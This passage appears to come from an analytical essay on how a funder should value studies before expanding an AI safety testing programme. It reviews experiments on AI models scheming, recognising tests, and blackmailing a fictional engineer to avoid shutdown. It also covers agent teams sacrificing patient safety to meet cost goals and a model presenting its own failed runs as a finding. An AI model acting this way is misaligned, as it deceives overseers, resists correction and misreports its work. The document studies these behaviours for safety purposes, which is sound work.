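In the example below, the expected effect is again 28 units per $1 million and the alternative is zero. The four channels are independent, and their combined standard deviation is about 87.

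| Question | σ | *s* | *m* | Value of a perfect answer | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do developers drop their own checks? | 60 | 30 | 54 | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| Will the tests lead governments to better or worse laws over 30 years? | 60 | 600 | 6 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| Does a pass bring the release date forward? | 20 | 20 | 14 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| How much staff time do the tests take up? | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

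The board is equally unsure about developers' checks and about future laws, and perfect answers to the two questions would be worth the same, but only the question about checks is worth a study. Researchers could measure staff time very accurately, but no plausible result would change the decision. Chávez and Henrion warn that a quantity can strongly affect how well a programme does without ever affecting which choice is best.

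If the alternative is worth 30 units instead of zero, fairly minor findings can determine the funder's choice. The study of developers' checks is then worth 20 units, the study of release dates almost 5, and even the study of staff time about 1. A funder should recalculate the ranking whenever its other options improve.

Ranking channels one at a time can also miss a useful combination. Suppose a programme does 32 units of good before two possible harms, each of which has an independent 50% chance of removing 20 units, so its expected value is 12. If the board learns only that one harm is real, expanding is still worth 32 − 20 − 10 = 2 units, so neither question is worth studying alone. But there is a 25% chance that both harms are real, which would make the programme worth −8. Answering both questions would let the board avoid that loss, which is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2 units. Two questions can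 also overlap, so that answering one leaves little to gain from answering the other. If several channels each seem slightly too small to matter, the board should calculate the value of studying them together.

The board can get rough figures for σ from the experts it consults about the probability of harm. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Vivalt said that individual researchers' predictions of study results were often far off, but that their average was quite accurate. She suggested using such predictions to find cases where people are unsure and a trial is most needed. Comparing the predictions with the result afterwards also shows whether it surprised anyone.

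### Writing down the stopping result

If there is a 50% chance that the board will explain away an unfavourable result and expand anyway, the study's value falls from 13.6 units to 6.8.

That is a realistic danger. Vivalt and Aidan Coville of the World Bank studied how policymakers respond to evidence. Vivalt gives the example of a policymaker who expects a programme to raise school enrolment by three percentage points. If shown a result of five, the policymaker accepts five, but if shown a result of one, the policymaker settles on two. This bias can be worse when people's jobs depend on the programme. A reader of *When is AI safety research harmful* disputed the common view that a research programme is easier to stop than to start, arguing that people whose pay depends on it may fight to keep it and outsiders may struggle to judge it. The foundation's testers would have the same stake in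 keeping their programme.

The board should therefore write down, before the study begins, which result would stop the programme. Some AI safety researchers already propose similar commitments for AI developers. Painter's *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* describes using tests of dangerous abilities to set thresholds that trigger action. The foundation would apply the same idea to its own spending.

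With a bell curve and an alternative of zero, Sudijono and colleagues' formula for the result at which the decision changes is

stopping result = −mean × *s*²/σ²

With a mean of 28, σ of 88 and *s* of 88, the board should stop only if the study's estimate is below −28. An estimate of −10 would not outweigh the board's reasons for expecting a benefit, even though it would look like evidence of harm. If *s* were 176, the estimate would have to be below −112. A board that intends to stop at any negative estimate is treating the study as if it had no error.

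Expanding only when the estimated effect is statistically significant is a different rule, and it can be a poor one for this decision. A significance test checks whether chance alone would often produce such a large effect, but it doesn't account for how bad each kind of mistake would be. A funder who starts out exactly undecided, and gives equal weight to equal amounts of good and harm, should expand after any positive estimate, even one that is far from significant.

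The board also needs to state its rule in terms of something the researchers will observe. In the earlier arithmetic, the tests did net harm once more than two-thirds of developers dropped their own checks. If checks find dangers in proportion to the effort spent on them, the tests also do net harm once developers cut their checking by more than two-thirds. Suppose the board expects a cut of half, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the study's error is 10 points. The study then gets a weight of 0.8, and the board's revised estimate passes two-thirds if the study finds a cut of more than 71%, so the written rule would be to stop above that figure.

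The researchers may want to look at the data halfway through, in case the harm is already obvious. *Expected Value of Sample Information* explains how to value medical trials that plan such looks in advance, including any savings from ending early. An interim result is based on less data, so it has to be more extreme. Half the data would double the variance of the error and raise the foundation's threshold from 71% to 75%. Even past 75%, the board might sensibly finish the study if the remaining data could still reverse the decision.

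The rule should also cover missing answers. A developer that has dropped its checks has a reason to withhold its staff records. Suppose developers would refuse to share them 40% of the time if the tests do harm and 10% of the time if they help. A refusal would then raise the probability of harm from 40% to 73%, and the board should stop. An unfavourable result from the study that is right 80% of the time would raise it by the same amount.

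## What tests of AI safety interventions have found

The foundation's study of developers' checks is imaginary, but researchers have run real experiments on several similar worries. Most compare AI models that differ in one respect. The experiment closest to politics compares people who read different news headlines.

### Warnings of extinction and present harms

Some critics think that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from the harm AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. If they are right, a campaign about extinction could leave the public less protected.

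Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online surveys between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short summary, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in subject but not tone. Participants then rated AI's potential for each kind of harm.

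The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower people's rating of AI's ability to cause present harms, and in the first survey that rating rose slightly. Even people who had just read about extinction thought present harms were more likely.

The second survey found weak evidence that the extinction headlines distract people from present harms. Readers of those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale (p = 0.051 after correcting for the number of hypotheses). The third survey asked 4,800 new people and found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance. Its p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.4, so a drop as large as the earlier one is unlikely. Someone who had paid for only the first two surveys might have dropped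 the campaign because of a result that did not replicate.

These surveys are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about present harms, at least for the next few minutes. They don't show whether it diverts news coverage, legislators' time or research money from those harms. A committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between the two topics, even if its members care about both.

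### Writing about misaligned AI

AI safety researchers write a lot about AI systems that deceive their makers and resist shutdown, and some of this writing ends up in the internet text that developers train models on. A model might learn from it that this is how an AI behaves, in which case the researchers would be helping to cause the problem they describe. This worry is called self-fulfilling misalignment.

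In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. The first model was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on similar text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, showing AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

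The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developer's goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The invented documents covered the situations in the middle column but not those in the last.

| What the model read | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
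|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra stories of bad behaviour made the model slightly worse, and only in situations those stories described. The stories of good behaviour had a much larger effect, which carried over to new situations.

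These figures come from models that had not yet gone through post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After identical post-training, the model with the extra stories of bad behaviour chose the misaligned action less often than the model that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct bad behaviour more easily when a model has already seen plenty of it. But the harm survived post-training in some versions where they added the stories only near the end of the earlier training. A funder who had tested the models only before post-training would have concluded that the stories do harm, which remained true after post-training in those versions but not in the first model.

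Training each model took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, so the researchers trained only one of each kind and don't know how much the results would vary by chance. The models were also small, and they were tested on choosing between two written options, which is very different from acting.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a larger test with the same invented documents. OpenAI used a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model it released in 2025. It trained one copy on documents about well-behaved AI, one on documents about badly behaved AI and one on neither. It then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training, which might have hidden the documents' effect.

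On the questions that Tice and colleagues had used, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. In most conversation tests, the copies trained on good and bad documents behaved similarly, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. Tests of agents, in which a model carries out a task by itself, showed no significant difference on average. OpenAI suspects that both kinds of document make a model more sensitive to the subject of alignment, but it could not rule out that they only make the model better at recognising a test.

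Together, the two experiments make it unlikely that a modest amount of extra writing about misaligned AI does much damage to a finished model. The best evidence that such writing does harm is the drop from 45% to 31% after filtering, because the filter removed text that people actually wrote. But it removed news and science fiction along with safety research, and OpenAI did not repeat the filtering experiment. These results don't show what would happen if only safety researchers stopped publishing.

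### Training models not to scheme

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that several leading models sometimes took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information. They trained OpenAI's models not to do this. According to eWeek's *AI Might ‘Scheme’ Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research*, o4-mini's rate of covert actions fell from 8.7% to 0.3%.

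The Decoder reports that, as a side effect, the training also made the models reason more explicitly about the possibility that they were being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such thoughts from the reasoning and rarer when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model has no reason to suspect a test.

The more often the model recognises the test, the more of the measured improvement could disappear. Suppose it does so in 95 of every 100 trials and always behaves well in those. The measured rate of 0.3% would then come entirely from the other five trials, where the rate would be 6%, still below 8.7% but twenty times the published figure. If the model recognised only half of the tests, the rate in the other half would be 0.6%, and the training would be nearly as good as it looks.

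Counting how often a model mentions a test would not settle which of these is closer to the truth. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models whose weights are public. They could distinguish test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance by examining the numbers each model computes internally. Some of this signal may reflect subject matter, since the ordinary conversations came from real users and the test questions came from benchmarks. The models hinted that they were in a test in at most 6% of their answers, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers those would be. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test.

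The anti-scheming results contain no evidence that the training made models behave worse in ordinary use. The danger is that a developer will be falsely reassured by the 0.3% figure and relax its other precautions.

### Safety arrangements for teams of agents

Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams, but developers mostly test single agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) examined whether good behaviour carries over from a single agent to a team and, where it doesn't, which arrangements restore it. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, and repeated the comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models.

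In one task the agents wrote software to decide which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of the 28 cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. These goals conflicted because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so even software that treated only 27 true cases would average $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

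Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer that tested teams on only one of these tasks could have misjudged how they would do on the other.

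Several sensible remedies did not work reliably. The researchers had agents review one another's code, added dedicated reviewers, required the manager's approval, told reviewers to concentrate on safety, and gave the team a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document of safety requirements and to appoint one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and authorized to change anybody's code. On the sepsis task, teams with both changes caught 32 percentage points more of the cases than an ordinary team, averaged across models. The safety lead alone added 26 points and the document alone added 15.

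Records of the agents' work suggest that teams did worse because their agents were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it missed patients, or fix the problem once they had noticed it. Accounting for those three steps reduced the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task from 24 points to 4. The safety lead restored the missing steps. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document, which did not restore them, helped by making each agent more cautious. The explanation fits the news task less well.

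In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for disreputable clients such as a company trying to evade sanctions. An independent ethics lead helped there too, at least with Claude Opus 4.1, which had the clearest gap.

The experiment identifies arrangements that make a team put more weight on safety. It can't show whether the extra weight is worth it, because every gain in safety was designed to mean losing money or readers. All the models also came from one developer. On the news task, even the best combination left Claude Opus 4.6 8 points behind a single agent.

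### Safety scores and general ability

Some safety scores rise as models improve in general, so a funder who checks whether scores rose after a project, instead of running an experiment, may not be able to tell whether the project caused the rise.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety benchmarks ranked 26 chat models in the same order as a capability score that combined twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. A correlation of 100% would mean an identical order, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to be less safe.

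| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

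The correlation between safety scores and capability can differ even within one benchmark. BBQ, a test of social bias, has some questions with a clear answer and others where the right response is that nobody can tell. Scores on the clear questions had a correlation of 77% with capability, while scores on the unclear ones had a correlation of −37%. Ren and colleagues point out that developers have nevertheless reported results on the clear questions as evidence of safety.

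When scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with general capability, a safety project may still have helped, but a better score is weak evidence that it did, because a larger model would probably have scored better without it. Suppose a developer's TruthfulQA score rises by 15 points after a funder pays for work on honesty, and the model's general improvement would predict a rise of 12. The project accounts for at most 3 points. If sycophancy stays level while the model becomes much more capable, the project may have helped even though the score did not change.

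The figures describe older models, such as Llama 3. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) repeats the warning but does not measure the correlations again. It proposes tests that compare how much harm people could do with and without a model, using safe substitutes for the dangerous tasks. These tests would come closer to measuring what a funder cares about, but large studies can take months, and new models come out faster than that. The bias test that Desai and colleagues found to track reasoning is a more recent example of the same problem.

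### A result that changed a developer's training

In tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this. Training the model on examples of good behaviour in thousands of similar scenarios lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3%, and with more data it fell to about 1%.

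Training on scenarios that resembled the test produced an apparently good result of 1% but did not improve the model's results in a broader automated audit that it had not trained for. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

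A different set of examples, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, worked better. It matched the best earlier result with about 1/28 as much text, and the model also did better in the audit. Anthropic trained only two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on the scenarios that resembled the test. Starting with Opus 4.5, it has trained every model with the newer methods, which also include documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI.

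Anthropic's case is the clearest example among these experiments of a result changing what a developer did, and there are few others. After its disappointing result with invented documents, OpenAI was interested in trying other kinds of text. None of the experiments is tied to a funder's decision to expand or end a programme. It was also easy for Anthropic to act on the evidence, because the people who ran the tests worked for the company that trained the model, they had a better method ready, and switching to it threatened nobody's job.

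The audit mattered more than the blackmail test in that decision. A funder can do the same by keeping one measure hidden from the programme's staff, so that they cannot work towards it. For the foundation's testers, that measure might be a review of dangers discovered after release.

### From small tests to larger ones

Several experiments at different scales have tested training on text about well-behaved AI, and the benefit found in the first has held up only partly. OpenAI's larger model showed it on similar questions but not in tests of agents. Anthropic had more success with documents about its constitution. Combined with stories, they cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in a separate experiment the benefit of such documents lasted through further training.

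Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, offer a possible reason for the difference. They invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, and gave the model documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, their largest model, with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although in conversation it still endorsed the rules about as strongly as before.

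Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven rules out of the examples. The documents raised obedience to those two rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. This evidence suggests that good documents help when later training teaches the same behavior, but can't make up for later training that is incomplete or slightly wrong. Anthropic paired its documents with careful examples of good conduct, while OpenAI deliberately left safety training out. This difference fits the pattern, but the two companies' experiments differed in too many other ways to confirm it. Baines and colleagues add that AI companies may use better methods than the public ones tested.

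Models that behave well in conversation have repeatedly misbehaved when acting as agents. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not as an agent. Testing only in conversation would have missed the problem both there and in the shipping experiment. Kutasov and colleagues report the most encouraging results, but say they have no systematic evidence on how their methods will work as models grow.

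### Effects that remain untested

These experiments were quick by the standards of medicine or social policy. Hoes and Gilardi ran all three surveys in under five months, and OpenAI published its larger test about two months after the experiment that prompted it. Researchers can work this quickly on technical questions because they can make several copies of a model, change one thing and run each copy as often as they like. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most of their arrangements about 30 times per model.

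Researchers can't make copies of a parliament or the AI industry to compare what happens with and without an intervention. Each experiment in the table therefore measured an effect close to the intervention and left out a more distant one that could change the conclusion about whether the intervention helps or harms.

| Safety measure | What researchers observed | Effect they did not observe |
|---|---|---|
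| Warnings about extinction | Opinions just after reading | New laws, budgets and news coverage |
| Writing about misaligned AI | Behaviour of models that read it | How far the same writing helps people make AI safer |
| Training against scheming | Covert actions in tests | Whether developers release models sooner |
| A safety lead for agent teams | Results on staged tasks | Whether companies then give agents riskier work |

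The right-hand column mostly concerns how people and companies react, and several of the most serious harms an intervention can cause come about through those reactions. If training against scheming works perfectly, but a developer releases a more dangerous model a year earlier because of that success, the experiment's result would still be a complete success. Effects on competition are especially hard to test because only a few companies build the most powerful models and each watches the others. If one adopts a safety measure, its rivals may find out and respond, so they can't serve as an unaffected comparison group.

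Researchers could narrow part of the gap by, for example, briefing a random half of a country's legislators on extinction risk and counting the questions that each half later asks about present harms. Legislators talk to one another, which would blur the comparison. Their questions are closer to laws than survey answers are, though they are not laws.

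## Deciding whether to wait for the answer

The study would follow the foundation's two developers for a year, and meanwhile eighteen others would go without tests that may help them. Whether the board should wait depends on how much of the tests' value would be lost by starting later, compared with what the board is likely to learn from the study.

### The longest delay worth accepting

The board can expand now, study first, or wait without studying. With unspent money valued at zero, expanding now is worth 28 units per $1 million, and a free, instant study that is right 80% of the time would raise that to 41.6. Suppose the study costs 2 units per $1 million of expansion, and the delay loses a share *d* of the programme's value. Studying first is then worth

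41.6 × (1 − *d*) − 2

which is more than 28 only if *d* is below about 28%. Waiting without studying is worth 28 × (1 − *d*), which is less than 28 however short the delay. If the expected value is positive and nothing new turns up, waiting always loses.

For other programmes, let *E* be the expected value of expanding now, *S* the value of the study and *c* its cost. If *E* is positive, studying first wins when

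*d* < (*S* − *c*) / (*E* + *S*)

For the last column of the table, we assume that the study takes a year and that the programme does the same amount of good each year until powerful AI makes it useless. If ten years are left, a year's delay loses a tenth of the programme's value.

| Study's accuracy | Value of the study (units per $1 million) | Highest delay cost worth accepting | Years that must be left |
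|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.4 | 7% | 13.5 |
| 80% | 13.6 | 28% | 3.6 |
| 90% | 22.8 | 41% | 2.4 |
| 100% | 32 | 50% | 2 |

A board that leans against expanding can wait much longer. The pessimistic board, which saw only a 30% chance of helping, would refuse on present evidence, so by waiting it loses nothing that it would otherwise have had. The 80% study is worth 12.8 units to that board, which should buy it unless the delay loses more than 84% of the programme's value.

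Waiting without a study can still make sense if something useful will happen anyway, such as a government announcing whether it will run its own tests. The same money may also buy more later. If AI tools would let $1 million pay for 30% more testing next year, and the delay loses 20% of the value, the board gets slightly more value by waiting (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). But it can't count on that saving if the tools will improve only because somebody pays for the expensive version today.

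### Short timelines

The board should wait for the 80% study if powerful AI is ten years away, but not if it is three years away, because a one-year delay would then lose a third of the value.

Most boards will be unsure which case they are in. Suppose there is a 25% chance that two years are left and a 75% chance that ten are. If the programme would do the same total good in either case, the board should average the losses from a one-year wait, which gives 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%. Calculating the loss from the average time left, eight years, would give only 12.5%, which understates how much a modest chance of very little time can matter.

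The board needs to know the date after which its tests can no longer do any good, which is different from the date artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. Some people think AGI is already here. According to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said so when the company launched GPT-6 Astra. His colleague Jakub Pachocki called the model the automated research intern he had wanted. Both were launching a product. The board's tests could remain useful for years after such an announcement, or only until next spring, if the industry settles on somebody else's tests then.

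As the time left gets shorter, a quicker study becomes the best option before expanding without a study does. Suppose the researchers could finish in three months, at the same cost, by accepting an accuracy of 75%. With three years left, the quick study is worth 31.9 units after accounting for the delay and the cost, compared with 28 for expanding now and 25.7 for the year-long study. With ten years left, the year-long study is slightly better, at 35.4 units compared with 34.1 for the quick one.

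Findings about AI companies also go out of date. If there is a 10% chance that developers' behaviour will have reversed by the time the board acts, a study with an 80% chance of being right when it is completed has a 74% chance of being right by then (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). The largest acceptable loss from delay then falls from 28% to 17%.

### Using AI to do the research

AI progress leaves less time for research, but it may also make research cheaper. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has been testing this on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Those two models lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

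The previous round, in October, shows how relying on AI for research could mislead a funder. It covered 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of Epoch's requirements on average, which would not be good enough from an employee. Models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. In a pilot experiment evaluating other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. An assistant that made the same mistake in the foundation's study might treat a gap in a developer's records as proof that the developer had dropped its checks.

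On the other side, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the model solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and that Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, got it to do interesting and useful original academic research. The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Hong and colleagues found that models did best on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse on tasks that called for judgement. Epoch has already handed part of its basic chart-making to AI.

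For the foundation, that suggests using AI to sort staff records and write the analysis code while people design the study and check the findings. Cutting the study's cost from 2 units to 0.5 would raise the highest acceptable delay cost only from 28% to 31%. A drop of five percentage points in accuracy would lose 4.6 units before any delay, more than twice the study's full cost, so the board should spend some of the savings on checking.

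AI can't make a year of developers' behaviour pass any faster. It helps most with questions about models themselves.

### Expansions that are hard to undo

The calculation so far treats expansion as final. But the board could expand now, run the study at the same time, and withdraw if the result is bad. How well this works depends on how much of the programme's effect would last after withdrawal. The table assumes a 10% loss from delay.

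| Choice (units per $1 million) | Nothing persists | Half persists | Everything persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand without a study | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Expand and study at the same time | 38.2 | 32.1 | 26 |
| Study first | 35.4 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| Wait without studying | 25.2 | 25.2 | 25.2 |

If none of the effect would persist, expanding and studying at the same time is best, because the board gets the first year's expected benefit and can still act on the result. If all of it would persist, a study run during the expansion comes too late to change anything, and the board wastes the 2 units it spends on it. Studying first becomes the better choice once more than about 23% of the effect would persist.

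The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why in a 1974 paper, as did Claude Henry in another paper that year. Someone who owns a valley and could flood it for a reservoir can build the dam next year instead of this year, but nobody can bring back the valley. Even if the dam looks slightly better on present evidence, it may be better to wait, because the owner can still build after learning more. The advantage of keeping a choice open is called *option value*. Henry showed that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages, and forget that they will learn more later, take irreversible steps too often. If everything persists, a foundation that compared only 28 with zero would expand, and would miss the 7.4 units it could gain by studying first.

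Money is one of the things a funder can't get back. If the testers need a $5 million secure laboratory that lasts ten years, their budget may show it as $500,000 a year. But if the board ends the programme after two years, it also loses the $4 million not yet charged to the budget.

Other effects can be harder to reverse than spending. Developers may have dismissed the staff who ran their own checks, or a regulator may have written the foundation's pass into its rules. Publication is the extreme case. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know how it works, and each had kept the secret. Then the staff of the American magazine *The Progressive* worked it out and printed it, and no later decision could make it secret again.

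Waiting can have irreversible effects too. Doctors can often postpone treating a chronic illness until they know more, but not an acute one. A model that is about to go on sale resembles the acute case, because the chance to test it before release will soon be gone. An AI safety course is more like the chronic case, because most of this year's applicants could take it next year. During a delay, the foundation's testers may also find other jobs, or a legislature may finish its AI bill without them. When waiting also closes options, Arrow and Fisher's argument no longer automatically favours waiting.

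Short timelines make delay more harmful, but they also leave less time to rebuild checks that developers have dropped. With three years left and half of the effect persisting, expanding while the study runs is worth 30.5 units and studying first is worth 25.7. If more than 78% of the effect would persist, even the simultaneous study isn't worth its cost, and on these figures the board should expand without a study. That conclusion is uncomfortable and depends heavily on the 60% chance that the tests help.

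### Four choices from health care

Health services face the same problem with new treatments, and British health economists have worked out the choices in unusual detail. *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) describes four: approve a treatment, approve it while research continues, allow it only in research, or reject it. "Only in research" means that patients can have the treatment only by taking part in a suitable study. The paper starts with the same test as the foundation's bar, which it calls cost-effectiveness. A treatment is cost-effective if it produces more health than the same money would produce elsewhere in the health service.

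Seven questions lead to the choice. Reworded for a funder, they are:

1. Does the programme pass the bar on present evidence?
2. Would expanding it commit much that nobody can recover?
3. Does more research seem worthwhile?
4. Could researchers do that research if the programme expanded, and if it didn't?
5. Will other doubts clear up with time?
6. Is the research worth its cost?
7. Is expanding now worth what it gives up, including any research it would prevent?

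The fourth question is easy to overlook. Once doctors can prescribe a treatment freely, a randomised trial may become impossible, because withholding the treatment may seem unethical, few patients volunteer, and the maker has little reason to help. A testing team that already has its $20 million would also have little reason to help, and once all twenty developers take the tests, no developers are left to form a comparison group.

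The table gives a programme that might suit each choice.

| Choice | When it fits | Possible AI safety example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The evidence is good, or more research would cost more than it is worth | Appointing a safety lead in a company's teams of AI agents |
| Approve while research continues | The programme passes the bar, research remains possible, and the funder can withdraw | A course that follows its graduates and the applicants who narrowly missed a place |
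| Only in research | Expanding would prevent the research or be hard to undo | The foundation's tests, offered only to developers in the study |
| Reject | Neither the programme nor research on it is worth its cost | Publishing a full set of biological weapons test questions with the answers |

Experiments support appointing a safety lead, and a company that regrets the decision can reverse it in an afternoon. The course suits the second choice because its funder has to run it to learn what graduates do, and can stop after any year. In the last example, publishing the questions would be permanent, and trusted testers could get most of the benefit by sharing them privately.

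For the foundation's own tests, the third choice would mean recruiting, say, eight more developers that agree to share their staff records, and drawing lots to decide which four get the tests first. The other ten would have to wait. If the tests help, those ten would go without the benefit in the meantime, so the board should be able to say what it expects to learn by making them wait.

Claxton and colleagues conclude that a programme must pass the bar to get ordinary approval, but that passing is not enough. It can be right to reject a programme that looks good and reconsider it later if a large upfront cost is at stake and an important doubt will soon resolve itself. A price cut can sometimes move a programme from "only in research" to approval, but a treatment that may do serious harm can be a bad idea even if it is free. Similarly, making the tests cheaper would not stop developers from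 dropping their own checks.

### Expanding in stages

The foundation could expand from two developers to six, look at the results, and then decide whether to go to twenty. Suppose the board spends a fifth of the money now, the loss from delay is 10%, and half of the effect would persist. If the first stage teaches the board nothing extra, this plan is worth 34.8 units. That is better than expanding fully while the study runs (32.1) but worse than studying first (35.4), because the plan's value is a weighted average of theirs.

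A stage is worthwhile because it improves the study. If the extra developers raise the study's accuracy from 80% to 85%, the staged plan is worth 38.5 units and beats every other choice. The board should therefore choose the first developers based on how much it can learn from them. The four keenest would be easiest to sign up, but the board would learn less from them because they are the least likely to drop their own checks.

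Some harms don't appear until a programme is large. Customers and regulators may take little notice of a pass when the scheme has six developers, but start to treat it as proof of safety when it has eighteen. Only then would a developer gain much by relying on it, and each earlier stage could look better than the last. Rare harms are also easy to miss. If a pass leads to a disastrous release once in every 200 releases, there is a 90% chance that a stage covering 20 releases will show nothing wrong. The board can watch for early signs, such as an insurer asking for a pass instead of asking about a developer's own checks, but good early results shouldn't reassure it much about these harms.

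A small first step may also be irreversible. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to hunt. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues use the story to make a different point. Releasing a model's weights to a handful of users would carry a similar risk.

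Staging has a second limit, which is that some knowledge comes only from putting an intervention into practice. Claxton and colleagues give several examples from medicine, including rare side effects, the gradual improvements doctors make with experience, and the discovery of which patients benefit most. A testing team likewise learns through practice which tests developers take seriously. When the research can't be done without expanding the intervention, the board has to ask whether the knowledge is worth the risk of getting it.

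Expanding a programme temporarily to study it is sometimes worthwhile, even if the programme looks harmful on average. The pessimistic board expects expansion to do 26 units of net damage per $1 million. If it expanded for a trial period that accounts for a tenth of the programme's effect, it would expect to lose 2.6 units in that period and 2 more on the study. It would also expect to gain 11.5 units from knowing better what to do next, leaving a net gain of 6.9. The gain disappears if more than about 20% of the effect would persist after the board withdrew. The calculation also leaves out a moral difference from medicine, which is that the people whom a badly tested model might hurt have not agreed to the risk, as patients in a trial have.

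### When several funders decide separately

The foundation won't prevent harm by waiting if another funder pays for the expansion. If five funders are considering a harmful programme and each has an independent 20% chance of mistakenly backing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With ten funders, it is 89%.

Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. It can happen even when every funder is trying to do good and their estimates are right on average, because the most optimistic funder decides whether the programme goes ahead. The more funders there are, the further the highest estimate is likely to be above the truth. The problem is much smaller for programmes that help, since one funder's excessive caution doesn't stop another from paying.

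The 67% depends on the five judging independently. If they all rely on the same adviser, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance falls back towards 20%. Judgments in AI safety funding are probably less independent than in the example, because so much of the money comes from one organisation. That lowers the chance, but it also makes a second opinion less useful.

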